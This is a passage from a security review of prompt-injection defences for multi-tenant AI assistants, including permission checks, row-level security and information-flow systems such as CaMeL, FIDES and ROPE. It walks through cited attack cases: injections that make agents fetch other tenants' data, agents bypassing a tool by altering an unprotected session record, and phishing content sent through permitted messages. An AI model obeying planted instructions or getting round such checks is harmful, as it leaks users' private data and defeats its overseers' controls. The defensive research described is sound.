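Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), taken over all t ∈ E(p)

Here Rows(σ) is the data that the calls return, E(p) is the set of tenants whose data p may read, and Rows(t) is the data of tenant t. The model's behaviour doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee can hold even if the model follows every injected instruction.

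*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) likewise argues that authorization must be deterministic and stay outside the language model. AI can still help write and review the access rules, as long as people remain responsible for what the rules are meant to do.

Models can apply access rules, but not reliably. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested agents on tasks where a rule determined whether they could open a protected record. On 12 such tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra read records too early in 13.9% of runs. A general checklist reduced this to zero, so the model could apply the rule but didn't always do so before acting. A check in the database runs every time, even without a checklist.

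Filters that use AI to infer permissions have similar trouble. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on defences for RAG systems. One AI filter for role-based access reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, out of 1) of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter reached 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter, for confidential company information, caught only about 74% of what it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

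### Searching only what the user may read

Under Arceo and Narsing's rule, a search returns a document only if it is relevant and the policy permits the user to read it. Suppose a payroll clerk at North asks about late salaries, and the three closest matches are a ticket from South, a payroll ticket from North and a general ticket from North. The clerk's search returns the two tickets from North. If a receptionist at North asks the same question, the search returns only the general ticket.

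The program takes the user's identity from the sign-in token, so a receptionist who claimed to be the head of payroll still wouldn't get the payroll tickets, even if the model acted on the claim.

Arceo and Narsing tested the rule on OGX, an open-source server for AI applications. They used 300 synthetic documents, 100 for each of three tenants (finance, engineering and legal), with some overlap in topics. In each configuration, they ran 300 probes in which one tenant's user searched for another tenant's documents. Nearly all the probes returned forbidden text without the permission check, but none did with it.

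Another 90 probes used injections that tried to override instructions, impersonate someone with a different role, exploit a supposed debugging mode or manipulate the context. Without the check, 80% of these leaked data when the client ran the steps around the model, and 62% when the server did. With the check, none succeeded.

The injections leaked less often than the plain questions, and Arceo and Narsing attribute the leaks to ordinary relevance search. The result of 0 out of 90 is therefore not evidence that the model resisted the injections. It could have followed every one, and the search would still have returned nothing forbidden. More persuasive injections wouldn't have made the test harder.

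The protection works only if the sign-in service assigns each user to the right tenant, each document has a correct owner label that nobody can change, and the search software applies the filter properly. The experiment used a mock sign-in service and clean labels, so it provides little evidence of how often these conditions fail at a real company.

The permission check added only about 19 milliseconds to a search, including 14 to contact the sign-in service and less than one to evaluate the policy. The model took three to seven seconds to answer. Running the whole process on the server added about three seconds, and client-side processing handled about twice as many requests at high load. Arceo and Narsing still recommend server-side processing where tenants don't all trust each other, because someone who controls the client could skip the check.

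Permission checks can also improve the answers. In a separate test where different tenants' documents were very similar, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 20% to 43%, because other tenants' documents no longer took up places.

A permission check at search time doesn't cover text already in the conversation. If the clerk leaves the payroll team on Tuesday, a conversation from Monday still contains salary tickets. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend checking permissions again at each turn and storing each tenant's conversations separately.

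### Filtering before or after the search

The software can filter documents by permission before the search, so that it searches only those the user may read. It can also filter after the search, by finding the closest matches in the whole collection and discarding the forbidden ones before the model sees them. OpenFGA's developer guide *RAG authorization* covers both approaches.

Filtering afterwards can ruin the search. In one of Arceo and Narsing's tests, the software fetched five times as many candidates as it needed and then removed other tenants' text. Recall, the share of the relevant permitted text that the search found, fell as the collection grew:

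| Pieces of text in the collection | Recall when filtering after the search |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

No forbidden text got through, but other tenants' documents filled nearly all the candidate slots. On a helpdesk with thousands of customers, North's assistant might report that there are no tickets about late salaries when there are dozens. Arceo and Narsing report that databases that apply the filter during the search keep recall at 1.000 at every collection size, and recommend such databases for real products.

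How much recall is lost by filtering after the search depends on how many forbidden documents compete with the permitted ones. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested an assistant's memory and found that filtering afterwards did not reduce recall, but only eight distracting items competed for a window of 20, so the permitted items always had room. Searching without a permission condition put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 context windows. When the software checked permissions first, none of 200,000 windows contained forbidden items.

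Liu and colleagues report that filtering afterwards exposes unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, a figure they credit to Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-first retrieval* (2026). This seems to contradict Arceo and Narsing, whose late filter let no unauthorised text through.

The two results probably count different things. Namboothiri's overview of the field describes authorization as a condition for defining which documents the search may consider. By that standard, a forbidden document that the software fetches and then discards has already been exposed, even if neither the model nor the user sees it. The 86.1% would then measure how often forbidden text enters the software around the model, where a bug or careless logging could release it. It shouldn't be read as the share of users who receive someone else's data.

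### Putting the rule in the database

When application code does the filtering, every query has to include the filter. If a vendor has 40 tools that each use 30 tables, there are up to 1,200 places where a developer could forget it. Forgetting it causes no error, and the tool returns data that should have been filtered out.

Row-level security, which Supabase's customers use, moves the condition into the database. The vendor writes a rule once for each table, such as requiring a row's tenant to match the current session's tenant, and the database applies it to every query from the accounts the rule covers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that these rules apply unchanged to pgvector, an extension that adds similarity search to the PostgreSQL database. A vendor can therefore protect document search the same way as ordinary records.

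In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) tested this approach with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. They compared a single PostgreSQL query with a split system that searched first, looked up the permissions in another table and combined the results in application code. The split system leaked data in 0.2% of 1,000 queries, while the single query leaked none. The single query was also faster for searches limited by tenant and category, taking 0.46 milliseconds instead of 1.77.

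This test is weak evidence for row-level security, although Liu and colleagues cite it as support. The 0.2% rate represents two queries out of 1,000, and both leaks came from filter bugs that Budigi and Sirigiri had simulated. The test shows how such a bug leaks data, but not how common such bugs are. The query they print also contains a tenant condition of the kind that application code supplies. A developer could forget that condition too, which could leak data unless the database also had a row-level rule.

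Row-level rules don't hide everything when tenants share an index. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that PostgreSQL, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch can reveal protected text through side effects such as the scores used to rank documents. The embeddings used for similarity search also need protection, because an attacker who obtains them can recover the approximate text.

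Questions about structured records need finer permission checks than questions about documents, and *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three such checks. If the receptionist asks what a colleague called Kim earns, the software should check whether the receptionist may access Kim's record, whether the receptionist's role covers payroll data, and whether to hide the salary field. These checks should run before the query. If two people called Kim work at North, the checks should also run before the assistant asks which one the receptionist means, since the list of names could itself reveal something private.

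### A tenant ID that the model can choose

Tools raise a problem that document search doesn't, because planted text can influence which tenant a model specifies when it requests data. Multi-tenant software commonly lets the calling program specify the tenant and returns the data if the user may access that tenant. This works well when the caller is fixed code, because an attacker would have to change the code or steal a credential to alter the request.

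Suppose an outside bookkeeper handles payroll for both North and South. While the bookkeeper is working on North's tickets, an injection in one of them makes the model request South's. The server checks whether the bookkeeper may read South's tickets, finds that they may, and returns them. Baig and colleagues express what one successful injection can reach as

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over all t ∈ E(p)

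An injection can reach everything the user is entitled to read, even when the permission check works correctly and the task involves only one tenant. In the system that Baig and colleagues studied, most users had access to few tenants, and the danger was greatest for people who managed many.

Their remedy, as suggested earlier for North's search tool, is to take the tenant from the user's credential and not from the model. This is close to Hardy's solution for the compiler, since the deputy no longer chooses among everything it has authority over.

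#### The experiment

Baig and colleagues tested this with hotel-management software. The user could access three hotels and was working on one of them. The agent had a tool for looking up reservations, in one of three arms:

- In arm A, the model supplied a hotel ID, and the server checked that the user could access that hotel.
- In arm B, the tool had no hotel ID, and the server took the hotel from the session.
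- In arm C, the tool was the same as in arm A, but the agent also had a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

The researchers ran 373 trials on eight model configurations. Some trials were harmless controls. Some used a plausible pretext, with the user asking for another hotel's figures to prepare a comparison. Others used an injection, either styled as an order from the system or hidden in a guest note. They judged the results from the server's log because an agent's own account might be wrong.

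The table shows the trials with the plausible pretext.

| Arm | Trials | Observed attempts to read another hotel's data | Attempts the tool served |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hotel ID, checked by the server | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| B: no hotel ID | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| C: hotel ID plus an instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In arm A, the tool served all 26 out-of-scope attempts. The 15 trials without an attempt all used GPT-5.6 models, which declined the request. In arm B, no request for another hotel succeeded through the tool, but in 12 of the 56 trials the agent bypassed the interface and got another hotel's data. It could do this because the test setup didn't protect the record of which hotel the session covered. A real system needs to keep that record in a signed credential that the agent can't alter.

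An identity provider signs such a credential with a private key, and the server rejects any whose contents no longer match the signature. Baig and colleagues tried seven kinds of missing, invalid or altered credentials on the live server, which rejected them all. They did not test whether the server accepted a valid one.

#### What the numbers mean

Despite the figure of 26 out of 26, arm A never broke the formal goal that Baig and colleagues set, because the user was entitled to see all three hotels and had asked for the comparison. A manager with three hotels might reasonably want this answer. The result shows that the server's check can't distinguish a request that fits the user's task from one that doesn't.

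The injection trials are better evidence of harm because the attacker wanted the data and the user did not. In arm A, 46 of 132 injections made the agent request another hotel's data, and the tool returned it all 46 times. The rate varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5 followed none of 26 injections and the GPT-5.6 models none of 30, but gpt-5.4-mini followed 18 of 36 (all fake system orders, none in guest notes) and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 27 of 36. A company that switched models could therefore get very different protection without changing its own code.

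Arm C offers some support for relying on the model. Claude fetched the other hotel's data in all 18 pretext trials in arm A, but in none of the 18 in arm C, where it had the instruction. Baig and colleagues reply that this zero is an estimate of how models behave. With 33 trials in arm C, the true failure rate could still be up to 10%, and it could change with the next model. The zero for the tool in arm B follows from the tool's design, so more trials wouldn't change it.

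Removing the hotel ID also causes a problem for people who need to compare hotels. For these cases, Baig and colleagues suggest a separate tool that lists the user's hotels and lets the agent select one, with the server checking the choice. But an injection can influence any selection the model makes. To keep the protection of arm B, the user would have to select the hotel in a menu that the model can't operate.

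These results all come from one company's system, and three of the four researchers work for that company. The two smallest models had only four trials each. The comparison between a tool with a tenant ID and one without should apply more widely than the rates for particular models, because it depends on whether a call to the tool can specify a tenant.

### What enforcement cost the database

Baig and colleagues also measured their approach on the company's live data, where it was far slower than Arceo and Narsing's 19 milliseconds. The main difficulty is that a credential can cover several hotels, so the database has to test whether each row belongs to any of them.

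Some ways of writing that test prevent the database from using its index efficiently. For a user with three hotels, the slowest version took 5,781 milliseconds. A version that turned the list of hotels into a small temporary table and matched rows against it returned the same rows in 101 milliseconds, 57 times faster. The faster version still needed an index on the tenant column, which about a fifth of the tables lacked.

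The company's live system used another method, in which application code adds the tenant condition to every query. A query took about 450 milliseconds this way, compared with 65 for the tenant condition alone. Most of the difference came from a filter for deleted records, which also lacked a suitable index. A query took about one second with 10 hotels, but with 15 the database switched to a different search plan and took ten seconds.

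Each request also opened a new database connection, which added 638 milliseconds. Software normally reuses connections to save time, but a reused connection could keep one user's permissions and apply them to the next user. The connections in this test ran over a private network link, so the delay would probably be shorter if the server and database were in the same place. Baig and colleagues had earlier called the delay negligible but withdrew that claim after measuring it.

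They also designed a stronger version, in which the database rejects any query that would bypass the tenant rule. With 20 hotels, it took about 1.5 seconds, compared with ten for the live method. However, they had tested its refusals only on a local copy, because installing it required approval to change the live database. In the live system, code that bypasses the application's filter can still read every tenant's data.

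Links between tables can also break isolation. A hotel's reservations might all be assigned to the correct tenant, but one can still point to a guest record that another hotel created. In the worst case, 15.72% of the rows crossed between tenants this way, and every crossing record the researchers inspected contained a name and a phone number. The tenant condition therefore has to cover every table in a query. A helpdesk could have the same problem if North and South shared a list of contacts.

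Real data is messier than synthetic test data. In one large table, over three quarters of the rows had no tenant, so the filter hid them from everyone. This is safe, but an assistant that counted or added up the table's records would leave those rows out and give a wrong answer. Three settings in the company's list of tables were also wrong until the researchers began checking the list automatically against the database.

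### Credentials that carry the user's permissions

All these checks depend on the requesting user's identity, which a shared service account hides. With a delegated credential, the assistant acts on behalf of a particular user, and the database applies that user's permissions.

Okta's *Agentic RAG architecture* names OAuth token exchange as a way to do this. The assistant sends the clerk's token to the identity provider and receives a new one for the ticket database. The new token can identify both the clerk and the assistant, expire after a few minutes and allow only reads. Okta also recommends that agents hold no standing access between tasks.

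When one agent passes work to another, the second should get no more authority than the first had. Surapani and colleagues describe a well-formed chain of delegation as one in which authority can only shrink at each step. They also want a check at every tool call, because a credential issued at the start of a task doesn't show that each later action belongs to that task. They identify the lack of limits on combined actions as a major gap. For example, an agent might be allowed to read any one salary for a legitimate purpose, but nobody has decided whether it may read all of them in an hour.

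Delegation limits the assistant to the user's permissions, but an injection can still misuse them, as EchoLeak did. Narrower credentials reduce what can be misused. *AGENTCAP* (2026) points out that agents often keep the same credentials for a whole session, so an injection can redirect an agent that already has permission to act. It replaces these broad credentials with capabilities in Hardy's sense, each an unforgeable permission for something specific. A program between the agent and its tools checks every call against these capabilities. In controlled scenarios, this blocked every unauthorised action and no legitimate ones, though such scenarios rarely include the unusual requests that real users make.

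It is less clear whose credential to use when several people will see the answer. If the payroll clerk asks about a salary in a channel that the receptionist can read, the database allows the request because the clerk has permission, but the receptionist also sees the answer. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI agents serve shared workspaces authorization must follow the audience* observes that such systems check permissions when they retrieve data but not when they show the output. One solution would be to retrieve only what everyone in the channel may read, although in a large channel that might be very little.

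### Separate models and disposable sessions

A company can also give each department its own copy of the model. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for companies that run models on their own servers. Human resources and finance, for instance, would each have a separate model instance, document index and memory. The paper's "burn-after-use" mechanism also destroys uploaded documents and conversations when a session ends, so that a later user or attacker cannot find them.

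In 55 attack tests on the separation between departments, including some with stolen database credentials and exposed logs, the defence had a reported success rate of 92%. The remaining risks came from misconfigured credentials and from logging systems that the departments shared, both places where the separation was incomplete.

Destroying the sessions worked less well. Across 72 tests of whether data survived on the user's device, on the server or in a cache, the average success rate was 76.75%. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as "complete session ephemerality", which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of nearly a quarter. Deletion is still useful when it works, since an injection can't persist in a deleted conversation. But deleting every session also prevents the assistant from remembering the user's preferences, such as how the clerk likes the weekly report.

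Giving each tenant a separate model is expensive. Zhang and colleagues put the hardware for one large model at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a vendor with a thousand customers could hardly buy that much for each of them. Arceo and Narsing think separate models are usually unnecessary, because a shared model can't leak one tenant's documents if they never enter another tenant's context window. The main exception is a model trained on a customer's private data, because it might repeat that data to anyone and a permission check on the search wouldn't catch it.

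## The case for controlling where data can flow

The first attack at the helpdesk passed every permission check. The harm came from letting the outsider's email determine where a salary figure would go. Some researchers therefore want a program outside the model to record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. The program would then block any action that sends data to someone not allowed to read it or that results from a stranger's text. This approach is called information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it for ordinary software in 1976.

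Surapani and colleagues think a tool call should go ahead only if the requester has the authority to make it and the content that prompted it is allowed to trigger it. A permission system checks only the requester's authority.

### Labels on a payroll file and an email

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each item a label with two parts: the people who may read it, and whether its source is trusted. When a program or model combines items x and y into a new item z,

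readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and z is trusted only if x and y both are.

Suppose North has a trusted payroll file that only the payroll team can read or edit. The outsider's email is untrusted, and the outsider and all of North's helpdesk users can read it. If the assistant writes a summary that draws on both, the summary is untrusted and only the payroll team may read it.

The software checks these labels before each tool call. A consequential action, such as changing a bank account, may go ahead only if everything that led to it was trusted. A message may go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents. If the email makes the assistant send the summary to the outsider, the call breaks both rules.

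*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows an outgoing message if it satisfies either rule. The clerk can then deliberately send an employee's salary to a mortgage lender, even though the lender isn't a permitted reader, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision.

The rules cover only the routes a developer has listed as ways of sending data. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as harmless by default, but the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an image in a reply. A chat product that loads images would have to check replies too, which their design allows.

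Labels also spread quickly. It is hard to tell which parts of the context window a model used, so it is safest to assume that its output depends on everything it has read. Once the assistant has read the outsider's email, everything it writes in that conversation is labeled untrusted, and it can no longer change a bank account for the clerk. Practical systems try to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions.

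### CaMeL plans before it reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answers by name, for instance to display a summary, without receiving their contents.

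Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so that the document goes to the attacker.

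The CaMeL system (short for "capabilities for machine learning") also tracks the data. Suppose the payroll clerk asks the assistant to send Kim a payslip, using the address in Kim's latest ticket.

1. The privileged model sees only the clerk's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the ticket, gets the address from it and sends the payslip there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the ticket and tags it with its source and permitted readers.
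3. The quarantined model finds the address in the ticket. The interpreter stores the address in a variable, with tags carried over from the ticket.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter gives the proposed call and its tags to a policy, which allows or denies it.

Planning ends before any model reads the ticket, so planted text can't add a step. The text can still change the address, but the policy can refuse an address from an untrusted source or require the clerk's approval. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as ordinary Python functions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an address taken from an untrusted email is still marked untrusted when it reaches the sending step.

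Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. But *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an attacker who sees a tool call that CaMeL's policy refused, and its contents, can learn about the private notes behind it. Showing only which tool was refused is harmless. A vendor that uses CaMeL therefore has to be careful about who can read its error messages.

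### FIDES reveals only what it can afford to

CaMeL's program can contain branches for different results, but the privileged model has to write them all in advance. FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the model plan one step at a time.

When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the label of the conversation so far. It shows the model anything that wouldn't make the conversation less trusted and replaces the rest with named variables. For example, the model might receive an email's arrival time but only a variable in place of its text. The model can pass the variable to another tool, query the text through a quarantined model, or open the variable to reveal the text. Opening it makes the conversation untrusted, which blocks later consequential actions.

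Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES queries the quarantined model for such a request and accepts only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second query puts the details into a variable, whose contents go to the calendar tool but not to the planning model. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can accept it even from an untrusted email. An attacker could still cause a false yes and add an unwanted meeting to the calendar.

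The guarantee behind this kind of tracking is called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls that an agent makes, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two sets of stored data differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

For a given series of calls, then, changing Kim's salary would change nothing an outsider can see. But the choice of calls can still reveal information. If the assistant writes to an outsider only when Kim earns more than a certain amount, the outsider learns something about Kim's salary from whether a message arrives. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would essentially mean banning all publicly visible actions after the agent reads a secret.

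### Six patterns for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) places CaMeL in a wider family of designs. The guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

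| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document wrongly classified |
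| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and the planning model handles its answers by name | Change the hidden answers |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Change the content that passes through the program |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Plant text in the results, since this pattern is aimed at malicious users |

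All six patterns limit what the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is necessary because general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. They would rather developers build agents for narrower jobs.

The action selector would be safe for a helpdesk bot that only sends customers a link to their last order or the password page, but it would be useless to the payroll clerk, who wants the assistant to read and summarise tickets.

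### What the systems stop and what they cost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. The original version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the injections appear where untrusted text naturally would, such as in an email body. A program checks the final state of the accounts, for instance whether money moved, so the score doesn't depend on grading by another model.

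Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and what share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when no attack was present.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policy checks, nothing hidden | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
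| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with policy checks completed 50%. Hiding untrusted text helped, since an agent with the same checks but no hiding completed 42%. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

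The zeros need qualification. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, but Costa and colleagues removed them after inspection. Across all the agents, they excluded cases where the policy had blocked the action or allowed it by design, or where the attack only changed some text. They had also marked as untrusted every data field that any AgentDojo attack targets, whereas a real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

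CaMeL's results vary with the setup. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL needs a detailed description of what each tool returns, because the privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen. They added these descriptions and compared five models with and without CaMeL, on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They turned off CaMeL's data policies, so the test measured only whether planted text could change the plan.

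| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL (949 cases) | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

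With GPT-5.5, CaMeL made the agent less useful without stopping any attack that would otherwise have worked. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to show the benefit, and that every leading model has failed against attackers who adapt to it. So the case for using CaMeL with a strong model depends on attacks that this benchmark doesn't contain.

### When one agent instructs another

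CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database, and one sent messages. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address as well.

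The first two agents kept the planted text away from their planning models. But the coordinator then put the summary into its written instructions for the messaging agent, whose planning model treated them as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. All the successful attacks against CaMeL in the table above worked this way.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects instructions that contain anything from a tool. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against it. On the industrial tasks, it lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

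### Letting the request set the rules

All these systems have trouble when the user wants the assistant to act on something it reads. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the assistant to open a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as its policy required. The payroll clerk who asks the assistant to do what a ticket requests would have the same problem.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's request to determine which sources to trust. Before the task starts, a model called the router reads the request but no outside content. For each sensitive input to a tool, such as the payee of a payment, the router chooses where the value may come from. This could be the request itself, a sender whom the user named and the email system has verified, or the user's own protected records. The agent can then read anything and change its plan. When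 it tries to make a payment, ordinary code checks that the payee appears in full in text from a permitted source.

If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the account given in the head of payroll's email, the check allows an account number from that email but blocks one that appears only in a stranger's email, even if the stranger claims to be the head of payroll. Rewording the stranger's email can't change the decision, because the check isn't based on the content of untrusted text.

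Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark whose 60 tasks often require the agent to change its plan. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. Among the other systems with low attack success rates, the best completed 18.3% of tasks, and CaMeL completed none. An automated attacker that kept revising its injections did hardly any better against ROPE.

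The router has to be a good model. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, and with cheaper models the attack success rate rose to as much as 5.8%. Preventing the router from loosening any default rule brought the rate back to zero, but the agent then completed only 15 to 18% of tasks.

ROPE also blocks legitimate work when the right value appears only in text that an attacker could have written. In one test, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number was only in the bill, so ROPE refused the payment. This type of problem accounted for 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked something. North's payroll team could have the same problem whenever a new employee's bank details arrive in an uploaded form.

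Ma and colleagues say that fixing this would require a model to judge what the user meant, which would again give attackers something to manipulate. They suggest that users make more specific requests and that platforms verify the origin of more documents.

### False content in a permitted message

An attack can succeed without changing the agent's plan or the recipient. In one successful attack on ROPE, the user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The article contained an instruction to send Alice a link, and the agent did so in an extra message. Alice was a permitted recipient, and ROPE doesn't restrict the wording of messages, so she received a phishing link from a colleague's assistant.

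Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE across both benchmarks, 21 put harmful content into a permitted message like this. Another 23 only changed what the agent told its user, such as by making it recommend the attacker's hotel, and involved no tool call that ROPE could have checked. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value be determined entirely by text that an attacker could write.

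CaMeL and FIDES have the same weakness. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which FIDES would then deliver as the user asked. They say a stricter policy could also require a message's content to be trusted. But the assistant could then never send anyone a summary of an outsider's email, which is a routine task for a helpdesk.

Labels also don't solve the problem of false content that contains no instructions, such as a wrong sales figure in a shared document. Even if a label shows that the figure came from an untrusted document, the user still doesn't know whether it is correct.

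### Approvals and policies

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's developers, argue that the usual comparison overstates how much these systems reduce an agent's usefulness. It compares FIDES, which must finish a task without breaking any rule, with an undefended agent that has no such restriction. In real products, an agent without such rules often has to ask the user before each consequential action. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3%, while FIDES completed 50.1%.

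They also built a new agent, Prudentia, which uses the labels and policies when it plans its actions. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without user approval. When it needs approval, Prudentia can ask the user to approve a whole document instead of each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten.

This is a good reply for products that ask before each action. However, many users turn the questions off, as Invariant Labs reported of Claude Desktop, and they would notice only the lost tasks. The tests also assumed that people approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. Approving a whole email seems especially risky if it contains text too faint to see, because approval marks every instruction in it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of safe approval screens to future work.

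CaMeL also requires users to specify security policies and keep them up to date, which is partly why Debenedetti and colleagues say it does not fully solve prompt injection. Like Supabase, they warn of approval fatigue. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires ordinary users to think about such policies, and hopes for well-chosen defaults instead.

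Information-flow control has started to reach products. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that FIDES was available as an experimental feature in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for GitHub's command-line coding assistant and for MCP, and uses the attack through a public GitHub issue as an example. With correct labels, the software can block that attack because anyone can read a comment on a public repository, but not the private repository's contents.

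Labeling data correctly may be the hardest part for an ordinary company. Costa and colleagues used each email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, and acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely, so a label could leave out some readers. Listing too many readers is more dangerous. If North's payroll file is in a folder that someone once shared with the whole company, a label copied from the folder's permissions will list every employee as a reader, and the software will let the assistant send salaries to any of them.

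## The case for limiting what the assistant can do

If North's payroll folder has the wrong label, information-flow control may let the assistant send salaries to the wrong people. An assistant with no way to send anything can't make that mistake. Some engineers therefore assume that injections will sometimes succeed and avoid giving any one assistant all the abilities an attack needs.

### Official advice on a risk that remains

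David C argues that some risk of injection will remain whatever defences companies use, so they have to manage it through design. He suggests designers work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the task "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

He also recommends a rule from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, North's assistant would have only a stranger's privileges while reading a stranger's email, so it could do little more than open a ticket.

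David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Developers built databases into websites before most had dealt with the risk. Attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

Governments gave more specific advice on 1 May 2026, when six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. In one scenario, which resembles North's helpdesk, an agent that sorts support tickets checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker who has compromised one component uses those stale permissions to reach account data, billing and refunds.

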